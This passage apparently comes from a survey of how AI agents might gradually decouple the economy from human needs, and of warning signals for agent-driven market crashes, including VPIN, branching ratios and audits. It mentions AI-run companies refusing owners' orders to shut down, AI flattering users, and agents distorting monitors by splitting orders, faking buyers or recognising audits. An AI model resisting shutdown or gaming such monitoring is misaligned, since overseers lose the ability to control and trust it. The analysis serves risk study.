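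Separation could also make slow decoupling worse. Outside buyers can spread a crash, but they also give agents a reason to produce things that people want. If people own 2% of an economy and make 2% of its purchases, its companies have little reason to serve them.

Another proposal from Tomašev and colleagues might ease this conflict. Everyone would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Demand would then come from people, even in a partly separate market. The system would need proof that each account belonged to a different person, or one operator could collect thousands of allotments. More capable agents might still bid better, and people without agents would need another way to take part.

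### Do human owners stay in control?

Even if people earn no wages, someone still owns the machines. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that capital income would go to people by default. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition might push any wages they earned down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition also doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because a person can let an AI invest freely and still keep the profits.

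Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands. Davidson's rough guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose control, but an economy could serve a few thousand owners very well and still stop serving most people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with few savings could be left unable to support themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.)

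In reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, and that owners can lose control while keeping their titles. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king can no longer decide how to spend it, as medieval kings could with customs revenue.

Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power openly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. The example therefore supports the idea that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not the idea that power is lost unnoticed.

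Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as protest and political conflict. People who lost their jobs and influence would probably resist long before the process was complete. They might not win, but the process would be far less smooth than the word "gradual" suggests.

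Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and governments would let themselves lose power, because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. Kulveit replies that leaders of large institutions often serve the institution more than they control it.

Davidson had also tried to build the best case for the other side in the original post, before Kulveit replied. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and hundreds of officials and executives fail to agree on what to do. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

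### Would companies without customers run out of money?

A company that sells nothing to people still has bills to pay. Suppose a group of AI-run companies has $1 billion and trades only within the group, except that in each round of trade it pays a fifth of its remaining money to outsiders for electricity, chips and rent. After ten rounds, it has about $107 million left. This is why final demand, the spending of buyers who want a product for its own sake, normally keeps businesses serving people's wishes.

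The group could keep going in several ways, however:

- **Capital.** A fund with $10 billion and a 5% return can spend $500 million a year without a single customer, much as universities live on endowments. But the return has to come from somewhere, so this works more easily for one fund than for a whole economy.
- **Subsidies.** In the example, $200 million a round would replace everything the group loses. A government might pay that for years if it thought that its security depended on AI.
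- **Assets of their own.** If the companies owned the power plants and chip factories, as in Critch's story, the money would stay inside the group. Energy and materials would then limit it more than sales would.

AI systems might also become customers. In *When AIs become consumers*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff imagines AI systems that earn cryptocurrency and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. A company that sells computing would earn the same money from them as from people. But an AI system that buys computing power to do its job better is investing, and someone still has to want the result of that job. Human demand becomes unnecessary only if an owner, a government or an AI system pursues growth for its own sake.

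Weak demand could instead cause a slump. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes an island where workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to a few owners. The owners eat ten of each a day and want no more. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can move to picking coconuts and may be better off because fish are cheaper. If machines then take over the coconut picking too, the workers will have no wages to spend and the owners still won't want more food. Most of the equipment would stand idle, and people would notice at once.

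Much therefore depends on what owners do with income they don't need. If they stop investing, output falls. If they give the money away or governments tax it, other people can spend it. Growth that leaves people out requires owners, or the AI systems acting for them, to keep reinvesting without planning to use the proceeds. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, criticizes economists for often assuming that the basic structure of the economy will survive AGI. One such assumption could be that final demand must come from people, but nobody has shown that it would fail.

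### Could the law require human owners?

Governments could require every company to have human owners, however much of the work AI systems did. Davidson would want such a rule unless there were strong evidence that the AI systems were trustworthy. Some legal scholars favour a different approach. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property, would give them a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a form of corporation run by AI systems. In response to the worry about disempowerment, it notes that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

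That answer is partly convincing, because a government that loses an election has to leave office whether or not the voters have jobs. But it depends on elections continuing to work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A rule about ownership could also fail if a person held the shares but understood nothing about the company. The rule would be more effective if it required that owners be able to change the company's goals, collect its profits and shut it down. Countries would still be tempted to attract business with weaker rules, as they do in Critch's story.

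### What would count as evidence

Nobody has observed an economy that stopped serving people because AI systems replaced them. The case for the danger consists of scenarios, reasoning about incentives, and comparisons with oil states and kings. The inflated payment volumes on blockchains show money moving in circles, which isn't an example of companies surviving without customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI for signs that users' beliefs, values or actions are becoming less their own. It treats the economy-wide danger as a separate and more permanent kind of disempowerment. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents, so the early stages could look like ordinary competition for jobs.

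Several observations would support the argument:

- AI-run companies keep growing for years with hardly any sales to people or governments and no new money from human investors.
- Owners order such a company to pay out its profits or shut down, and cannot make it obey.
- Governments that come to live on AI revenue cut public services or political rights more than similar governments that still tax mainly workers.

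The argument would be weaker if owners and voters regularly redirected or closed AI-run companies, even at a high cost, or if those companies shrank whenever they lost their human customers. It would also be weaker if AI did most of the work in a country for many years while elections stayed competitive and public services remained good. Rising output would not settle the question, since both sides expect it.

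Because the process is supposed to be gradual, proponents of the argument can always answer that it has not gone far enough yet. A fairer test would start with industries where AI already does nearly all the work, and check every few years whether the owners can still change what their companies do. Even if they could, this would be only partial evidence against the argument, because a single automated industry still has human customers, courts and voters around it.

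## Warning signals and how well they have worked

A check every few years might catch a change that takes decades, but a market can crash within minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that reveal the danger in advance. A useful signal has to give people time to act before the trouble starts, raise few false alarms, and keep working once the agents know about it.

False alarms are a serious problem because crashes are rare. Suppose a market crashes on 2 of every 1,000 trading days, and an alarm goes off before 90% of crashes but also on 5% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it gives about 2 correct warnings and 50 false ones. If a regulator halted trading at every alarm, more than 95% of the halts would be unnecessary.

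Agents that know about an alarm may change what it measures. If they expect trading to halt when it goes off, they have a reason to sell just before, as investors may have done in China in January 2016. A trader with a large order can split it up to avoid setting off the alarm. An accurate alarm may even seem false if traders act on it and prevent the crash.

### VPIN: one-sided order flow

VPIN (Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading) measures how one-sided recent trading has been. Its main purpose is to protect market makers, who lose money when they keep buying from traders who know that the price is about to fall. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O’Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call such order flow toxic and argue that market makers withdraw when they face too much of it. The calculation has four steps:

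1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. Public records usually don't show this, so the method infers it from price changes. If the price doesn't change during a minute, half of that minute's volume counts as buying. If it rises by one standard deviation, 84% does.
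3. Take the difference between buying and selling, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the bucket's volume.
4. Average the result over the last 50 buckets.

For example, a bucket of 40,000 contracts with 28,000 bought and 12,000 sold has an imbalance of 16,000/40,000, or 0.4. If all 50 buckets have this imbalance, VPIN is 0.4. Because the buckets are filled by volume, VPIN updates more often when trading is busy. On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, it updated 137 times instead of the usual 50.

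Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reported that toxicity had increased in the hours and days before the crash. López de Prado told reporters that VPIN would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker", a remark Andersen and Bondarenko quote in their slides, *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*. In the 2012 paper, VPIN passed its 90th percentile at least two hours before the crash, but a tenth of all readings are above that level by definition, so passing it is not unusual.

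Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from a complete record of trades in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the crash. At 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sell order began, VPIN was about 0.53. It had been higher on 26 (4.3%) of the earlier days since January 2008, so a trader watching for that level would have seen it about once a month. With the newer method of separating buying from selling, VPIN had exceeded its level just before the crash on 49 days (8.1%). It reached its record only after the crash was over, which contradicts an earlier claim by Easley and colleagues that it was already at a record at 2:30.

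Andersen and Bondarenko also explain why VPIN peaked so late. The original version counts all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose during that minute, and as selling if it fell. In a slow market, a bucket spans several minutes and some of the buying and selling cancels out, but in a very fast market, a bucket fills within one minute, so the imbalance is 1 whatever traders were doing. In their example, the same trades in 1,000 contracts produce an imbalance of 0 at the original pace, 0.4 at twice the pace and 1 at six times the pace. For about a quarter of an hour during the crash and the recovery, buckets filled in less than a minute. When they classified trades in blocks of equal volume instead of by minute, VPIN still rose before the crash but never reached an extreme level.

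The newer version avoids part of this problem, because even a bucket that fills within a minute can be balanced if the price hardly moves. But it uses the size of price changes to estimate buying and selling, so it partly measures volatility, which tends to persist anyway. The VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, explained 21% of the variation in the size of the next price move, compared with 11% for the newer VPIN and 2% for the original.

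Easley and colleagues' own tests show that VPIN contains some information. More than 84% of price moves above 0.75% within one bucket came when VPIN had just been in the top quarter of its range. But high readings were often false alarms. They divided that top quarter into five bands and checked whether the price moved by more than 0.75% at some point before VPIN left the band. It did so in 52% of cases with their standard settings, and in 79% with the settings that worked best in the same data. A move of 0.75% is small compared with the E-mini's fall of almost 5% in under five minutes on 6 May.

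VPIN can also miss a crash. On 8 June 2011, natural gas futures fell 8.1% and bounced back within seconds while VPIN was low. Press reports blamed a typing error or a faulty trading program. Easley and colleagues reasonably reply that VPIN should detect only volatility that comes from toxic order flow. But a regulator of AI agents would especially want to catch faulty programs.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reply in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics attacked a method they do not advocate. This objection has some merit for the tests of the original version, but not for the count of 49 days, which uses the newer one. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still describes the source of VPIN's forecasting power as disputed. Easley and colleagues disclose a financial interest in VPIN, for which they had applied for a patent.

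Manipulation would be another problem if AI agents traded on VPIN. In the original version, the last price in a minute determines how the whole minute's volume is classified, so one small trade at the right moment could reclassify thousands of contracts. Easley and colleagues proposed a contract that would let market makers insure themselves against a rise in VPIN, but it would also give its holders a reason to make VPIN rise.

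### The branching ratio: price changes that trigger others

The branching ratio is the share of events, such as trades or price changes, that earlier events triggered. To estimate it, researchers fit a self-exciting process, a model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ), summed over all earlier events.

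- μ is the rate at which events arrive from outside, for example because of news.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier event.
- h describes how much an earlier event adds to the current rate. It shrinks as the event recedes into the past.

The total area under h is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Those events trigger others, so each outside event leads to a family of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events on average, including itself. With n = 0.8, the average family has one outside event and four triggered ones, so the triggered share is 80%, the same as n.

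This is the same as the amplification formula for loop gain, but n counts events and ignores their size and direction, so five price changes could leave the price where it started. A high n can also occur without anyone reacting to anyone else, because a trader who splits one order into many pieces produces a burst of related price changes.

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to changes in the E-mini's price from 1998 to 2010, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The ratio was about 0.3 until 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attribute the increase to automated trading. When they kept the number of price changes each day but randomized their times, the estimated ratio was far lower, so the ratio does not simply measure how busy the market is.

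The ratio behaved differently on two days in the spring of 2010 when share prices fell sharply. On 27 April, after a cut in Greece's credit rating, it stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, with a similar fall and similar volume, it climbed from an average of 72% to 95% at the peak of the Flash Crash. By 2:30 p.m., about 11 minutes before the steepest part of the fall, it was already higher than 95% of readings, while the pace of trading still looked much as it had on 27 April.

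Two chosen days cannot establish a false-alarm rate, although the contrast is striking. Filimonov and Sornette's method produces a reading every five minutes, or about 80 per trading day. If 5% of ordinary readings exceed the threshold, it would give about four false alarms a day, probably in clusters. A regulator would need a higher threshold, and might then lose most of the 11 minutes of warning.

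Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found no increase in the ratio. They argued that traders react to events over periods from fractions of a second to many days, which a 30-minute window cannot capture. When they fitted two months of data at a time and allowed the influence of past events to fade slowly, the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They also generated artificial data in which the ratio was always exactly 1 and only the speed of reactions increased over the years. Filimonov and Sornette's method produced a false increase in these data, similar to the one in the real market.

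If Hardiman and colleagues are right, automation sped up the market's reactions without adding to their total, which bears on whether faster agents make falls deeper or only quicker. The ratio would also be useless for measuring how close the market is to danger, because the market would always be on the edge of it. They left open whether sudden changes in the ratio over ten minutes could still warn of a flash crash.

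Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that long windows create their own error. Suppose price changes arrive at random, about one a minute in a quiet hour and ten a minute in a busy one. Nobody is reacting to anyone, so the true ratio is 0. But a model that assumes a constant rate of outside events can fit the busy hour only by treating some price changes as triggered by earlier ones. In their tests, mixtures of this kind produced estimates of the ratio close to 1.

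Later work mostly supports them on this point. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the outside rate vary and strongly rejected a ratio of 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (2021) finds that assuming a constant rate causes an error of up to 0.3 for windows of several days, but only a small error for windows of up to two hours. Both studies come from Sornette's side of the argument. Even so, a varying outside rate explains the high estimates better than a market that has been at the critical point since 1998. The studies are weaker evidence on whether the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 was real, because short windows still miss slow reactions.

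The 2021 study also finds that the ratio tends to be higher at times of day when automated trading seems to dominate and there is little news. This suggests that the ratio partly reflects programs reacting to one another. But a related model of individual shares, in *Modeling bid and ask price dynamics with an extended Hawkes process* (2022), shows the same delay as VPIN. The strength of traders' reactions in IBM and Amazon shares peaked on 7 May, the day after the crash.

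In a market of AI agents, the ratio would need recalibrating whenever the agents became faster. An agent could also easily distort it, raising it by splitting orders or lowering it by waiting a random interval before each reaction.

### Critical slowing down: slower recovery from shocks

A system close to a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) proposed it as a general warning sign for systems as different as lakes, climates and markets. It is appealing because an observer needs only a record of the system's fluctuations and doesn't have to know what causes them.

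A simple loop shows why it should work. Let x be the gap between a price and its normal level, and suppose that reactions carry a fraction k of the gap into the next round:

next gap = k × current gap + new shock.

As the loop gain k approaches 1, gaps last longer, each gap is more like the one before (higher autocorrelation), and the same shocks produce bigger swings.

| k | Rounds for a gap to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
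|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.95 | 10.3 |

An observer should therefore look for rising autocorrelation as well as rising variance. Variance can also rise because outside shocks have become bigger, but bigger shocks don't change the autocorrelation in this model. If k creeps up over months, the method may give months of warning, but if k jumps when buyers leave, it may give none.

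The record in markets is mixed. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found evidence of critical slowing down before the October 1987 crash, but mixed or insignificant results for the 1997 Asian crisis, the end of the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that the variance of major US and European share indices tended to rise before crashes, but their autocorrelation did not. They concluded that these crashes were probably not tipping points of the kind the theory describes.

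The 1987 result is interesting because portfolio insurance had created a known feedback loop that grew for years. But when analysts study past crashes, their choice of how to remove the long-term trend or how much data to include can make a signal appear or disappear. Share prices are also difficult to test because they already change little from one day to the next. The test therefore depends on measuring temporary deviations from a normal level that nobody can observe.

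The speed of AI agents adds a timing problem. If they react in a tenth of a second, a gap that takes 13.5 rounds to halve does so in 1.35 seconds, so daily prices would not show the slowdown. The method may work better for records such as inventories or billing codes, where an auditor could correct an error and measure how quickly the error returns.

### Low volatility: years of unusual calm

The theory of shared risk limits implies that calm markets encourage borrowing, which makes the next shock worse. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested whether calm comes before crises, using data from 60 countries spanning up to 211 years.

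They estimated each country's volatility from its share prices and compared it with a slowly moving trend. They then measured separately how far volatility had been above and below the trend in the preceding years, because if trouble can follow both unusual calm and unusual turbulence, the two effects may cancel out in a test that uses only the level of volatility.

Long periods of low volatility predicted banking crises, including in data the model had not used, but the level of volatility did not. Low volatility also tended to come before a build-up of credit and bank borrowing, as the theory suggests. This is the best historical evidence for any of these signals because it covers many crises in many countries and supports the proposed mechanism as well as the forecast.

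Low volatility is a poor guide to when a crisis will come. The warning builds up over several years, so it might justify asking banks to hold more capital but not halting trade on a particular afternoon. It also gives false alarms. US share prices were exceptionally calm in 2017, for example, but no US banking crisis followed in the next five years.

Prolonged calm should lose less of its value as a warning signal than VPIN once it is widely known, because nobody can easily fake years of calm across a whole market. If lenders treated calm as a reason for caution, they would reduce the risk, but calm would then be a weaker predictor of crises. The signal's relevance to AI agents depends on whether they borrow, since a market of agents that spend only prepaid money could be calm for years without building up debt.

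### Kohli's fragility index

The fragility index is the only one of these market signals designed for AI agents. Kohli developed it to forecast the market-wide price falls that AI agents managing people's savings might cause. A regulator could calculate it from the agents' combined trades, public prices and an estimate of how much trading moves prices:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s/(1 − k).

- Y describes how strongly a given amount of trading moves the price.
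- σ is the daily volatility of the stock market.
- s measures how much the agents' combined net trades vary from day to day, as a fraction of normal daily volume.
- k is the estimated loop gain. It equals the price move per unit of agents' trading, multiplied by the agents' trading per unit of the previous day's price move.

The numerator measures how much the agents' combined trades move the market, and the denominator accounts for how much those trades trigger further trades. Suppose Y is 1, volatility is 1.2% a day and s is 0.04. With no feedback, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.2 = 24. It rises to 25.5 if k is 0.06 and to 48 if k is 0.5.

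Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies, which varied randomly in features such as the agents' share of the market, the number of AI providers and the use of automated risk rules. Each ran for five years. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict tail losses, the rare large falls that agents cause, in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and checked it on the other 80.

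The table shows each measure's hold-out R², the share of the variation in logarithmic tail losses that it predicted in those 80 economies. A negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

| Measure | Hold-out R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' combined trades | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
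| Similarity of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Similarity of agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of AI providers | −0.01 |

The index clearly beat the alternatives, and a count of AI providers was no use to a regulator for predicting market-wide losses. The index's forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 39 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when the median loss was 87.

Removing the loop gain left the score unchanged, so the successful part of the index measures the size of the agents' combined trades in a volatile market. The test provides no evidence that the loop gain, which is meant to capture endogenous feedback, works. Kohli attributes the unchanged score to weak feedback in these economies, which arose because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. The loop gain should matter more near the point where selling sustains itself, but the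 test hardly covers that case, where a warning would be most valuable.

The design of the test also favours the index. The index's formula is derived from the same price-impact rule that the simulation uses, but the rule in a real market could differ. The test also compares different economies, while a regulator watches one market over time. An index can correctly rank markets by risk without rising before a crash in any of them.

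Ordinary volatility would have been a poor alternative warning signal. In one simulated ten-year economy, it was 19.5% a year without AI agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. The correlation between one day's return and the next went from −0.06 to −0.09, so an alarm based on rising autocorrelation would also have missed the agents' effect. The agents changed rare large falls much more than ordinary days, which make up most of any average.

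Collecting the data would be difficult because no company sees all the agents' trades. Kohli proposes that each company add up its clients' trades and that the regulator receive only a combined total, with some random noise added to protect privacy. The noise can cause false alarms. In a test of a trading limit that used such a total, with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise made the limit active on about an additional 23% of all trading days. The limit then reduced tail losses by 24% instead of 41%. With 10 million clients, the noise made no difference.

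### Candidates for commerce and office work

Markets for services and chains of office records need other signals, because many of them have no continuous price. The field evidence suggests three candidates. Researchers have measured parts of each, but none has a track record as an early warning of decoupling among AI agents.

**Gross volume against final purchases (only proposed).** This signal is the ratio of all payments to final purchases. In the earlier example of the customer who buys market reports, it rises from 1 in January to almost 27 in April. A steep rise while final purchases stay flat is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a problem, because useful trade between agents also raises the ratio.

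Identifying final purchases is the hard part. In Ling and colleagues' study of x402 payments, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to about 235, depending on the estimate of independent demand. An operator who knew the rule could also route circular payments through wallets that look like independent customers. The lead time is unknown because nobody has checked whether a rising ratio comes before a collapse in activity.

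**The share of inputs written by other agents (only proposed).** An auditor would calculate what share of the documents an agent relied on came from other agents. If the share rises from 20% to 80%, fewer outside facts may be entering the chain of agents. Experiments on model collapse support this idea, since keeping some original data in each round of training limited the damage, but they do not establish a warning threshold for hospitals or banks.

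Simply counting AI-written documents can make outside evidence look scarcer or more plentiful than it is. Eight AI-written summaries of separate laboratory tests contain a lot of outside evidence, while eight articles that people copied from one press release contain very little. Tracing each claim to its origin and counting independent observations would be better, but this requires records of where each document came from, which agents or their owners could remove or fake. Software that detects AI text is a weaker substitute because it makes mistakes and does not check whether the text is true.

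**The gap found in random outside audits** has been tested as a measurement but only proposed as a warning. An auditor picks records at random, finds out what really happened, and calculates the average difference between the two. For a medical bill, the auditor could compare the billed visit with a recording of it. This gap measures decoupling directly, whereas the other signals measure conditions that might lead to it.

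Random audits are an old method, and their precision is easy to calculate. If 10% of records are wrong, an audit of 400 will usually put the error rate between 7% and 13%. An audit of that size can reveal a serious problem but not a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, an auditor would need about 3,800 records from before the rise and another 3,800 from after it. A clinic could not audit that many records every week, though a large insurer might do it every year.

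Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, already reviews random samples of claims. Its reviewers generally check the claims against the medical record, so they would miss an AI scribe's errors in that record. An audit that used recordings or asked patients could find those errors, but it would cost more and intrude more on patients' privacy.

Publicising audits does less harm than publicising the other signals. When an agent cannot tell which records the auditor will choose, the easiest way to pass is to keep all of them accurate. This protection disappears if the agent can recognise an audit, for instance because only audited visits are recorded. Audits are also too slow to warn of a market crash.

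### The signals compared

| Signal | Data needed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPIN | Trades, with estimates of buying and selling | Tested on futures. High before many large moves, but its record in May 2010 came after the crash | Rises automatically when trading speeds up |
| Branching ratio | Exact times of trades or price changes | Tested on futures. Unusually high about 11 minutes before the steepest fall in May 2010 | Estimates depend heavily on the model and window, and the false-alarm rate is unknown |
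| Critical slowing down | A long, regular series of prices or errors | Tested on past crashes, with mixed results | Gives no warning when a large shock or sudden loss of buyers causes the crash |
| Long periods of low volatility | Decades of share prices | Tested on banking crises in 60 countries, with good results | Cannot say when a crisis will start |
| Fragility index | Agents' combined trades, market volatility and price impact | Tested only in simulation, with an R² of 0.56 | The feedback term added nothing, and no test covers a real market |
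| Gross volume against final purchases | Payments, with the final buyers identified | Only proposed. Studies of blockchain payments measure parts of it | Final buyers are hard to identify and easy to fake |
| Share of inputs written by other agents | The origin of each document | Only proposed. Model-collapse experiments give indirect support | Counts documents instead of independent facts |
| Gap found in random outside audits | A random sample of records and independent evidence of what happened | Tested as a way to measure errors, but only proposed as a warning about AI agents | Slow and expensive, and impossible where nobody can observe the ground truth |
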